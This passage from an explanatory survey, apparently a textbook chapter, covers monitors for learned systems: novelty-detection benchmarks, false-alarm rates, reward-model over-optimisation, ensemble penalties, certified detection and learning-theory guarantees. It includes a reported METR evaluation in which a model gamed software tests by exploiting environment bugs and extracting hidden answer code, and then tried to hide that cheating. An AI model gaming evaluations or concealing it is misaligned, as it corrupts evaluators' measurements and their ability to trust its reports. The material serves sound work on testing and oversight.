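| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| Severe noise | 81.6% | 0% | 18.4% | 76.9% | 8.5% |

Severe fog is mostly an appearance-only shift, because the network still found the runway in 71% of the images. The OOD monitor rejected nearly all of them. Medium frosted blur is closer to a value-only shift, because it nearly doubled the network's error rate but barely affected the four image properties. Each monitor accepted about 85% of the errors. With severe noise, the OOD monitor scored perfectly on residual hazard because it rejected every image, as it did for five of the 15 corruptions.

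### What the usual scores conceal

Most research on novelty detection reports AUROC and *FPR95*, the false positive rate when the true positive rate is 95%. AUROC is the chance that a random bad case gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal one. It covers all thresholds, but a working monitor uses only one threshold.

FPR95 uses a single threshold, but researchers set it in two ways. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) sets it so that 95% of normal cases pass, and FPR95 is then the share of bad cases that also pass without raising an alarm. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, sets it so that 95% of bad cases raise an alarm, and FPR95 is then the share of normal cases that raise a false alarm.

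In an invented example, monitor A scores 90% of bad states above every normal hour and the other 10% below every normal hour. Monitor B gives all bad states the same score, which is higher than 90% of normal hours and lower than the rest.

| Monitor | AUROC | Bad states that pass when 95% of normal hours pass | Normal hours that raise an alarm when 95% of bad states do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 10% | 100% |
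| B | 0.9 | 100% | 10% |

The two monitors have the same AUROC, but A does much better on one version of FPR95 and B does much better on the other. A is useful if the builders can accept missing one kind of failure entirely, and B if they can handle a false alarm every ten hours.

Neither score measures how long a detector takes to raise an alarm. *OOD-RL-Bench* measures this delay separately and finds that a detector can distinguish bad cases from normal ones well but still be slow to raise an alarm. In the cold store, vaccine at 5 °C reaches 8 °C after an hour in air at 20 °C, so an alarm after two hours would come too late.

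### Results for near and far shifts

*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) is a standard benchmark for comparing novelty detectors on images. It tests each detector on kinds of object that the network never learned. *Near* test sets contain objects that resemble the known ones, and *far* test sets contain images that differ more obviously. Near shifts are closer to a value-only shift, because the image looks fairly ordinary but the network has to give a wrong answer.

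Yahiaoui and colleagues used OpenOOD to test Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring, their method of counting how many limits an input breaks. These results are for a network trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of object:

| Method | Far AUROC | Far FPR95 | Near AUROC | Near FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own confidence | 0.85 | 51% | 0.76 | 66% |
| Box scoring, predicted class only | 0.92 | 35% | 0.76 | 72% |
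| Box scoring, averaged over classes | 0.95 | 22% | 0.79 | 66% |
| SCALE, which rescales the network's activations | 0.97 | 17% | 0.81 | 60% |

Averaged box scoring has less than half the FPR95 of the network's own confidence on far shifts, but is no better on near ones. An FPR95 of 66% means that either two-thirds of the unfamiliar images pass or two-thirds of the normal ones raise an alarm, depending on how one sets the threshold, and neither would be acceptable in the cold store.

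A change that helps detect far shifts can make near ones harder to detect. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object, Yahiaoui and colleagues first used features from only the layer just before the output. Adding features from three earlier layers raised far AUROC from 0.83 to 0.90 but lowered near AUROC from 0.80 to 0.77. Early layers respond to features such as edges and colours, which near images share with the normal ones.

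The gap between near and far shifts remains in newer work. *TINS* (2026) has an FPR95 of 0.2% on the far set iNaturalist (photographs of plants) but 62% on the near set SSB-hard. Near shifts aren't always this difficult, though. On CIFAR-100, its near FPR95 was 33%, compared with 63% for an earlier method.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) makes the test harder by using images from ImageNet's own validation set that don't belong to any of the 1,000 classes, so a detector can't succeed by recognising that an image came from a different collection. Across 21 detectors and a range of networks, the lowest FPR95 was 64.4%.

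Faulty test sets can make a monitor look worse or better than it is. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* cleaned 11 other test sets, and the best FPR95 fell from an average of 22.6% to 12.2%, so the detectors had been better than they seemed. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) traces an inflated gain in detection to differences between datasets instead of novelty. Builders should therefore look at some of the cases a monitor gets wrong before they trust its score.

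### When failures are rare

Benchmarks usually contain many bad cases, but real failures may be rare. Suppose the cold store fails in one of every 10,000 hours, and the monitor detects 95% of failures and gives a false alarm in 5% of normal hours. In 10,000 hours, or about 14 months, the monitor would give on average 0.95 true alarms and about 500 false ones. The technician would be called out more than once a day and would find a real failure on only about 0.2% of visits.

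In general, if failures occur with probability p, the monitor detects a share d of them, and a share f of normal cases cause false alarms, the number of false alarms per true alarm is

f(1 − p)/(dp).

If p is 1 in 10,000 and d is 95%, about one alarm in twelve is real when f is about 0.1%, and about half are real when f is about 0.01%. Whether one in twelve is good enough depends on how much work it takes to respond. At that rate, the store would have about ten false alarms in 14 months, which a technician could easily check.

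Raising the threshold to reach these rates also makes the monitor miss more failures. Suppose the anomaly scores of normal and bad hours both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. For 95% detection with 5% false alarms, their means must be 3.29 apart, which corresponds to an excellent AUROC of 0.99. Here is what happens to this monitor as the threshold rises:

| False-alarm rate | Failures detected | False alarms per true alarm | False alarms per true alarm if detection stayed at 95% |
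|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 526 | 526 |
| 1% | 83% | 120 | 105 |
| 0.1% | 58% | 17 | 11 |
| 0.01% | 33% | 3 | 1.1 |

With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the monitor misses two-thirds of the failures, and three-quarters of its alarms are still false. AUROC doesn't reflect this, because it compares one failure with one normal case, however rare failures are. *What Information Matters?* (2026) makes the same criticism and recommends scores based on *precision*, the share of alarms that are real, and *recall*, the share of failures that the monitor detects. Precision depends on how common failures are, so the builders should calculate it for a realistic failure rate rather than for the mix of cases in the test.

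A second check can help. Suppose a separate test follows each alarm, detects 95% of failures and wrongly confirms 2% of false alarms. If the monitor and the test make errors independently, together they detect 90% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or about 11 false alarms for each true one. The benefit will be smaller if both use the same temperature sensor, because their errors won't be independent.

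Low false-alarm rates are also hard to measure. At a rate of 0.01%, the builders would expect one false alarm in 10,000 normal hours. To observe ten, they would need about 100,000 normal hours, which is more than 11 years of hourly data from one store.

### Whether novelty is a good stand-in for error

The benchmark results measure how well monitors detect novelty, but the builders want to detect failures. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested how closely novelty matches failure. They simulated a perfect novelty detector, which rejected every image from a shifted dataset and accepted every image from the original one. They counted how many of the network's errors this detector rejected across 27 shifted datasets and two types of network.

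When the shifted images showed new kinds of object, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, all of them on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the researchers changed the images' brightness, blurred them or altered them to fool the network. In these tests, it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

A monitor may catch a smaller share of errors in real use, because novel inputs are usually less common there than in a benchmark. Suppose a network is wrong on 5% of familiar images and on every novel one. In a test with 1,000 images of each type, a perfect novelty detector rejects 1,000 of the 1,050 errors, or 95%. If only ten novel images appear for every 1,000 familiar ones, the detector rejects ten of 60 errors, or 17%.

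What counts as novel can also be unclear. As Guérin and colleagues made a set of images brighter, the network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%. These figures don't mark the point where the images stop being familiar. The researchers therefore recommend testing monitors on whether they reject the network's errors, which is easy to check when the test images have labels.

Whether monitors are tested on rejecting errors or detecting novelty can change which one looks best. Of the six that Guérin and colleagues compared, the box monitor rejected the largest share of errors but didn't stand out as much at detecting novelty. Leaving misclassified training images out of its boxes raised the share of errors it rejected from 75% to 77%, with no loss of precision. This supports the original design by Henzinger and colleagues, who used only correctly classified examples.

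Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better detectors can't fix the problem. A network learns only the features needed to separate its own classes. They trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its training hadn't required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so their activations overlapped, and a common distance-based detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

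Several popular remedies have similar problems. One is to add an "anything else" class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. Another remedy is to measure uncertainty caused by limited data, as the planning methods that use several networks do. This uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, even for inputs unlike anything in it. In Li and colleagues' experiment, more data made detection worse.

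Detecting errors directly is difficult too. In *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, Arunan J (2026) trained a monitor to predict an image network's mistakes. Three training runs that differed only in random seed gave AUROCs of 0.50, 0.91 and 0.96. This is a small experiment on one dataset, but it shows why the builders should train and test a monitor more than once.

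Even Guérin and colleagues concede that a network can't be right about a kind of object it has never learned, so it is never a false alarm when a novelty detector rejects one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) argues that novelty detection is useful throughout a system's development and use. It distinguishes gaps in the training data from gaps in the model, such as a traffic sign that the model failed to learn. Builders can use an alarm on a new kind of input to decide what data to collect, even if the model happened to get that input right.

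Dario and colleagues also argue that the monitor should reject inputs unlike the network's training data as a precaution, because nobody has shown that the network works on them. They consider the false alarms acceptable because fog and severe noise are rare. Li and colleagues reply that people often want a system to cope with such conditions, not just flag them, and that the two aims can conflict. When they trained a network to be uncertain about unusual images, its accuracy on images with changed appearance fell by more than 10%.

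The argument from precaution is strongest when unusual conditions are brief and a good fallback is available. A pilot can land without the camera system on one foggy morning. But if a hot summer keeps the compressor above 1.5 kW for weeks, the cold store's monitor will return "unknown" throughout, and the operators can't tell from its verdict whether the vaccine is also getting warm.

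## Testing the monitor under optimisation pressure

A monitor that performs well under distribution shift can still fail when a program searches for plans that the monitor will approve. To find out whether it does, its builders have to run such a search.

### Raising the pressure in steps

The test has five steps:

1. Freeze the monitor and its alarm threshold.
2. Have an optimiser search for the plan with the highest proxy score among those that the monitor passes.
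3. Repeat the search with a larger budget each time, for example 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 plans.
4. Carry out each winning plan somewhere safe, and measure its true value with an instrument that has no connection to the optimiser or the monitor.
5. Plot the proxy score, the true value and the alarm rate together against the budget.

In the cold store, the proxy score is the energy saved, and the builders can measure the true value by putting thermometers in vials of water. The alarm rate should cover all the plans the optimiser tries, because the winning plan has always passed the monitor and so has an alarm rate of zero whatever happens to the vaccine.

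Suppose 95% of the plans the optimiser tries are harmless and save between 0 and 10% of the energy, with all savings in that range equally likely. Another 4% spoil the vaccine but set off an alarm. The remaining 1% also spoil the vaccine, but they pass the monitor and save 50% of the energy. If no plan passes, the store keeps its usual settings and saves nothing.

| Plans compared | Average energy saved | Chance that the vaccine survives | Alarm rate |
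|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 99% | 4% |
| 10 | 13% | 90% | 4% |
| 100 | 35% | 37% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 50% | Almost 0% | 4% |

Silent passes appear in the test as a rising score, a falling true value and a flat alarm rate. As with the random errors in the first section, the monitor is equally accurate on a randomly chosen plan in every row.

If the score and the true value both rise while the alarm rate stays flat, the search is finding better plans. If all three rise, many of the new alarms may be false. If the true value falls while the alarm rate rises, the monitor is catching some of the bad plans but letting others through.

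The score may also stop rising early. Either the monitor is blocking every harmful shortcut, or the optimiser is too weak to find one. The builders can tell which by repeating the search without the monitor. If the optimiser then finds plans that spoil the vaccine, it was strong enough to test the monitor.

### Over-optimised reward models

The best-studied example of a score rising while the true value falls comes from language models. Developers ask people which of two answers is better, then train a *reward model* to predict their choices. They then optimise the language model to raise the reward model's score, which serves as the proxy.

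To measure the true value at every level of optimisation pressure, people would have to judge a huge number of answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs. The large model could then score any answer the optimiser found.

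They tested two optimisers. *Best-of-n* generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model itself. The researchers measured the pressure by the *KL divergence* between the optimised model and the original. This is the average, over the optimised model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become. For best-of-n, they calculated it as

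KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which is about 1.4 for 10 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000.

With both optimisers, the true score rose at first and then fell as the pressure increased. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the true score, R, well:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly they turn into losses. For best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation pressure.

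With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula for best-of-n gives:

| Answers compared | KL divergence | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 0.38 |

A tester who tried only 10 and 10,000 answers would conclude that the extra search made almost no difference. Testing numbers in between would show that the true score had already peaked and was falling. The formula can help testers predict the results of larger searches than they can run. Gao and colleagues chose it using searches of up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with searches of up to 60,000.

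Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the true score to the search moving outside the range of the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout that data, so the proxy continues to reward length after extra length stops helping. Random errors alone don't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus an independent error, and the true score and error are normally distributed with the same variance. Each point gained on the proxy then raises the true score by half a point on average.

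Testers can't use KL divergence to compare different optimisers. In these experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. A penalty on KL divergence may also only stop the search earlier. It didn't improve the true score at any given divergence, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

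The experiments don't test whether the large reward model's scores match what people want. They also don't cover deliberate manipulation of the proxy, because the language models were too weak to do it. Gao and colleagues caution that their formulas may break down for more capable systems.

### How much pressure the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that, as expected, proxies trained on more comparisons withstood more search, but they found no simple formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their proxies were hardly better than chance.

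Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit from a simple model. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the largest KL divergence allowed, σ the standard deviation of the true scores, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The average gain in true score is then at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

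When K is small, the amount of search limits the gain. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), the data limit it, and further search can't raise the ceiling. More data raises the ceiling, but slowly. If p is 1 and the search is unlimited, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the ceiling by only 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

The researchers tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They gave the proxies between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then searched up to 8,192 answers for each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, the highest true score closely followed the square root of log M, with an R² of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. A formula based on log M fitted almost as well (0.990), and one proportional to M fitted badly (0.571). The results clearly show diminishing returns but don't establish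 the exact formula.

Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in line with log(pM), so in best-of-n the number of answers can grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. But the gain they prove achievable depends on log(p√(2M)), which is about half as large. With 300,000 comparisons and p equal to 1, the two results put the number of answers anywhere from several hundred to several hundred thousand. The theory also assumes that the values of different answers are independent, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. Testers can use the rule to choose which budgets to try, but they still have to measure where the true value peaks.

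### Using disagreement as an alarm

A reward model outputs a score but doesn't indicate when that score is wrong. One way to detect possible errors is to train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty, as some planning methods do with models of the world.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons, starting from different random seeds. In some tests, they deliberately mislabelled 25% of the comparisons, because people often disagree about which answer is better. A larger reward model again measured the true value. The optimiser worked against one of three combined scores:

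- the mean of the five scores
- the lowest of the five
- the mean minus a multiple of their variance

Best-of-n sampling chose from up to 12,500 answers. The true score never declined when answers were chosen by the ensemble's lowest score or with a variance penalty, but it did decline when they were chosen by the mean and some labels were wrong. Compared with optimising a single reward model, using ensembles raised the final true score by up to about 30% when the labels were correct and 75% when some were wrong.

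Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The two pessimistic scores reduced the decline but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty on KL divergence. Preventing it with a single reward model required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five models disagreed during reinforcement learning. With noisy labels, the variance grew to about 2.5 times its initial value when the optimiser worked against the mean, but by only about 20% under the variance penalty. An alarm based on variance would have gone off fairly rarely with the penalty and much more often without it.

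In that experiment, the quiet alarm was a good sign because the true value held up. But an optimiser penalised for disagreement among the five models can also raise its score by finding answers that they all overrate. The alarm would be just as quiet, and only an independent measurement of the true value could distinguish the two cases.

### Errors that every member shares

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found several such errors. For each task and model size, the researchers fine-tuned five pretrained language models five times each, which gave them 25 reward models.

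These reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they often disagreed about the best answers. Two with different pretraining chose a different winner from 16 answers more than half the time. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining also worked better than those that differed only in fine-tuning. In a test with summaries of online posts, a larger reward model preferred the optimised summary to the original this often:

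| Reward model used for best-of-n | Optimised summary preferred |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Ensemble with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Ensemble with different pretraining | 90% |

Reinforcement learning still exploited errors that the whole ensemble shared. The share of helpful answers that contained lists rose from about 8% in the comparison data to roughly 50%. Summaries of online posts became twice as long. When the researchers rewarded factual accuracy instead, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made errors less likely.

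Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to ensembles being less informative far from their training data. The members tend to disagree about borderline cases similar to that data, but on very different cases they may all extrapolate the same pattern and make the same error.

The lists also show why an alarm that checks one answer at a time may miss the problem. A single list is ordinary, since about one in twelve answers in the comparison data contained one, but the frequency of lists changed. A pressure test should therefore also plot simple properties of the winning plans, such as their length or the share with a particular feature, even if nobody yet knows whether these matter.

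The amount of over-optimisation measured in the study also depended on which model judged the true value. The larger reward model, used as the first judge, had learned from the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. The researchers therefore repeated some of the evaluations with a separate language model that had not been trained on those comparisons. With this second judge, they measured more over-optimisation under reinforcement learning.

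These results are less favourable than those of Coste and colleagues, partly because the labels came from a different source. Coste and colleagues used a reward model to label the answers and added random mistakes, which don't consistently favour any kind of answer. Eisenstein and colleagues used real human judgments on two of their tasks. In one, people slightly preferred longer summaries, a pattern that every member of an ensemble could learn and exaggerate.

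### What a pessimistic score assumes

Later work has clarified when pessimistic scores should help. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three of Coste and colleagues' scores are limits or approximations of one formula. ("RLHF" stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Suppose the reward r for an answer is uncertain, with a known probability distribution. An imaginary opponent may replace this distribution with a worse one, but pays a price for changing it. The resulting score is

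r̃ = −β log E[e^(−r/β)],

where E is the average over the original distribution, and β sets the opponent's price. When β is very large, the opponent can change almost nothing, and the score is the mean. When β is close to zero, changes are nearly free, and the score is the lowest reward in the distribution. If the distribution is normal, the score is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

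Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer 10 points and the other two give it 0. The mean is 8 and the variance is 16:

| β | Exact score | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | −8 |

The variance penalty is a good approximation when β is large, but when β is 0.5 it gives a score of −8, even though none of the ten models gave a score below 0. If all ten models wrongly give the answer 10 points, the variance is zero, and both formulas give 10 for every β.

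A small ensemble also gives a poor estimate of uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five members, the typical error in the estimated variance is √(2/4), or 71% of the true variance. By the same formula, reducing the error to 10% would take 201 members. They add that the penalty is useful only if the variance reflects the reward models' actual uncertainty. Their work is theoretical, so it explains the assumptions behind each score but doesn't show how often real reward models meet them.

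Other recent methods measure uncertainty differently. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a penalty that grows with the distance between the reward model's internal features for a new answer and those for answers from the language model before reinforcement learning. The distance is scaled by how much the features normally vary. This could help far from the training data, where the members of an ensemble may all be wrong together. But the method also penalises good answers that are unusual, and it would give little or no penalty to a bad answer that looks familiar.

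*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies the idea to best-of-n by subtracting a multiple of the estimated uncertainty from each answer's score before choosing the highest-scoring answer. Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly to fit people's comparisons. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) argues that this approach needs pessimism too. If the data suggest that one answer is slightly better than another, but the estimate for the first is far less certain, a method that ignores uncertainty will still favour the first.

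The optimiser also works against all these penalties, so the builders have to repeat the pressure test with the penalty in place. Results for the original score don't carry over.

### Certified detection

Novelty detectors face the same difficulty as reward models. Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar found that box monitors, for example, can fail on inputs made to fool them (*Hack The Box*, 2021). A pressure test can reveal such failures, but it can't rule out failures its optimiser didn't find. Some researchers have therefore tried to prove that no small change to an unfamiliar input can make a detector accept it.

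In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) studied a monitor that returns "unknown" when an image network's confidence is below a threshold. They let every pixel of an unfamiliar image vary within a small range, then carried these ranges through the network with the same kind of arithmetic as in a proof by abstract interpretation. This gives an upper limit on the confidence for every image in the range. If the limit is below the threshold, the monitor returns "unknown" for all of those images.

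Training the network to keep this limit low can make it worse at its original task. Bitterwolf and colleagues considered the loss of accuracy small. Two years later, the same three researchers described the method as hard to train and said that it significantly limited accuracy. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (2022), they instead combined an ordinary classifier with a separate, certified detector. If there are k classes, the combined confidence in class y is

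P · q(y) + (1 − P)/k,

where q(y) is the classifier's confidence in that class and P is the detector's estimate that the image is familiar. Suppose there are ten classes, and a proof shows that P is at most 10% for every small change to an image. The combined confidence is then at most 0.1 + 0.9/10 = 19%, even if the classifier is completely certain. The detector adds the same amount to every class, so it doesn't change which class comes first. This lets the classifier keep almost all its accuracy.

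A certificate of this kind guarantees that small changes to a particular unfamiliar input won't stop the monitor from flagging it, whereas Cheng's robust boxes prevent only certain false alarms.

A certificate covers only the inputs the builders check and the range of changes they allow. In the cold store, the builders might certify that the monitor returns "unknown" for every state within 0.1 kW and 0.5 °C of the readings taken with the vents turned. The planner could still find a different vent position that produces readings outside that range. A certificate also wouldn't help with the open door, which can produce the same readings as normal operation.

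### A test that its subject exploited

One evaluation shows what can happen when the optimiser is a capable AI system. In June 2026, the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

The model sometimes raised its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task prohibited, both of which METR counted as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup.

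The estimated time horizon depended mostly on what METR did with these attempts, as METR's own figures show:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Far beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

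The three treatments resemble the verdicts "fail", "unknown" and "pass". Leaving the attempts out made the result very uncertain because it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

In this case, METR detected cheating attempts. If it had missed them all, its standard method would have counted them as successes and given an estimate of over 270 hours. Any undetected cheating still counts as success in all three rows. But the lowest figure may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it properly. The model's true ability could therefore lie outside the range of the three figures.

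A low rate of detected cheating would not have been conclusive either. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model also tried to hide its cheating. If a model gets better at hiding it, the detection rate can fall even though the model cheats just as much. METR adds that an evaluation's prompts can affect how often it observes cheating, so a difference in rates may come from the test rather than the model.

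### What a test report must state

A claim that a monitor withstood optimisation pressure means little without four details:

- **The optimiser.** Best-of-n and reinforcement learning put different kinds of pressure on the same score. In Coste and colleagues' tests, the pessimistic scores fully withstood the first but not the second.
- **Its budget.** The report should give the number of plans or training steps at every level tested, because the true value may start to fall just beyond the largest one.
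- **Its access to the monitor.** An optimiser might have no contact with the monitor, receive only its verdicts, receive its numerical scores, or be able to read its code. A monitor that withstands one of these may fail under the next.
- **How the testers measured true value.** They should state whether the instrument or judge shares any data, sensors or assumptions with the proxy or the monitor.

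The studies of reward models provide most of this information for best-of-n:

| Study | Largest search | What the optimiser works against | How the researchers measured true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 60,000 answers | A single proxy | The reward model that labelled the data |
| Coste and colleagues | 12,500 answers | The combined score, including any penalty | The reward model that labelled the data |
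| Eisenstein and colleagues | 64 answers | The combined score | A larger reward model trained on the same data, and a separate language model |
| Aouad and colleagues | 8,192 answers | A single proxy | The reward model that labelled the data |

In three of the four studies, the judge of true value also produced the training labels. This setup measures precisely how far the proxy departs from its labels, but it can't show whether the labels were wrong.

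The report should also state who controlled its publication. METR disclosed at the top of its post that it had tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published summary.

For the cold store, the builders might report that a sampling-based optimiser compared up to 10,000 plans per night and received the monitor's verdict on each one, but could not read the monitor's code. They might also report that they measured true value with thermometers in 20 vials, spread over every shelf and unconnected to the control system. If the operators later replace the planner with one that searches a million plans or can read the monitor's code, the builders have to run the test again.

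## What can be guaranteed about an alarm

A pressure test covers only the optimiser and budget the testers tried. Learning theorists look for guarantees that hold for every shift or attack of a stated kind, and they have also proved some guarantees impossible. Most positive results concern a program that learns a rule from labelled examples and can decline to apply it. In the cold store, the rule would predict from the readings whether the vaccine is acceptable, and declining would mean returning "unknown".

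### Accepting or rejecting new conditions as a whole

After conditions change, the builders may have thousands of new readings before a laboratory has tested a single vial. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, designed a framework for this case. The learner receives labelled examples from the old conditions and unlabelled ones from the new. It then either rejects the new conditions or accepts them and returns a rule. With high probability, it must meet two requirements:

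- *Soundness*: if the learner accepts, its rule is wrong in at most a share ε of new cases.
- *Completeness*: if the readings have the same distribution in both conditions, the learner accepts.

This kind of soundness is weaker than that of a proof by over-approximation, because it allows a small share of silent passes. Completeness prevents the learner from rejecting everything, but not from rejecting harmless changes. If a hot summer alters the readings, the learner may reject them even though its rule would still have worked.

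The learner needs the unlabelled readings because it assumes nothing about their distribution in the new conditions. Its guarantee covers only further cases from the same distribution, so if the planner's behaviour later changes, the builders have to collect a new sample and start again.

One theorem deals with *halfspaces*, which are rules that multiply each reading by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. Suppose there are d readings, the old data follow a standard normal distribution, and some halfspace is right about every case in both conditions. The algorithm then meets both requirements with a probability of at least 99%, using

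d^(O(log 1/ε))

examples from each set of conditions. Reducing the permitted error from 10% to 1% doubles the exponent. If a store with ten readings needed 1,000 examples for the first target, it would need about a million for the second.

The algorithm has two ways to justify accepting. If the old data contain both good and bad cases, it locates the boundary between them very precisely, then checks that few new cases fall where the remaining candidate rules disagree. If nearly all the old cases have the same label, it can't locate the boundary, so it predicts that label everywhere. It first compares the averages of the new readings, their products and their higher powers with those of a normal distribution. A close match limits how many new cases can lie beyond the boundary.

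For some other kinds of rule, the guarantee takes far more computation. Learning a convex region, which has no dents or holes, takes roughly 2^√d steps when conditions never change, but Klivans and colleagues prove that any algorithm meeting both requirements needs roughly 2^d. With 100 readings (d = 100), that is about 10³⁰ steps instead of a thousand, leaving out constants and the effect of ε.

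*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extended the framework to networks that predict a number, such as the vaccine's temperature. For a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units (a common type of artificial neuron), the running time is polynomial in the number of readings and in 1/ε. This result requires training data within a fixed range and a condition that limits the influence of rare extreme values. For more general networks, the bound on the running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the first layer, so the bound is of little use for large networks.

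The extension also needs a limit on how extreme the true values can be in the new conditions. A value that occurs once in a billion cases will probably not appear in the sample, but it can dominate the average squared error if it is large enough. The cold store meets this condition easily, because the vaccine can't get much hotter than the outside air.

Both versions have a weakness that matters more to the store. Let λ be the smallest sum of old and new errors that any single rule in the learner's class can achieve. Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid an error proportional to λ. Suppose a reading of 5 °C always meant good vaccine in the logs, but the planner now turns the vents every night, so the same reading always means spoiled vaccine. Any rule based on the reading is wrong about every case either in the logs or now, so λ is 1 and the bound allows the rule to be wrong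 every time. Completeness still requires the learner to accept if the sensor shows the same mix of readings as before.

### Rejecting individual states

Rejecting a whole set of conditions is a blunt response when only some of the states are strange. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, let the learner reject individual cases. They also allow an adversary to replace any of the new cases, knowing the learner's code, its training data and the rule it has learned. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

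1. Learn a rule h from n labelled examples.
2. Take a batch of n unlabelled new cases. Look for another rule that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the batch, counting only cases that the algorithm has not yet rejected.
3. If there is such a rule, reject every state on which it disagrees with h, and return to step 2. Otherwise, apply h to the remaining cases.

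The true rule agrees with h on every training example, so it is one of the rules step 2 can find. If h were wrong about more than a share ε of the remaining cases, the search could not have stopped. Rejectron never rejects a training example, so it should rarely reject new cases from the same distribution.

The proof gives one bound for both kinds of error. With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron misjudges at most a share

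ε = √((2d/n) · log₂ 2n) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

of the batch, and would reject at most the same share of ordinary cases. Here d is the *VC dimension* of the class of rules, the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. It is 2 for rules of the form "acceptable between a and b". With δ at 1%, the bound is 7.6% for 10,000 examples and 0.9% for a million.

In new conditions, the share of cases Rejectron rejects is at most the share it rejects in ordinary conditions plus the *total variation distance* between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If a fifth of the hours change, Rejectron may reject up to about 28% of all hours with 10,000 examples. If the old and new states don't overlap, it may reject everything.

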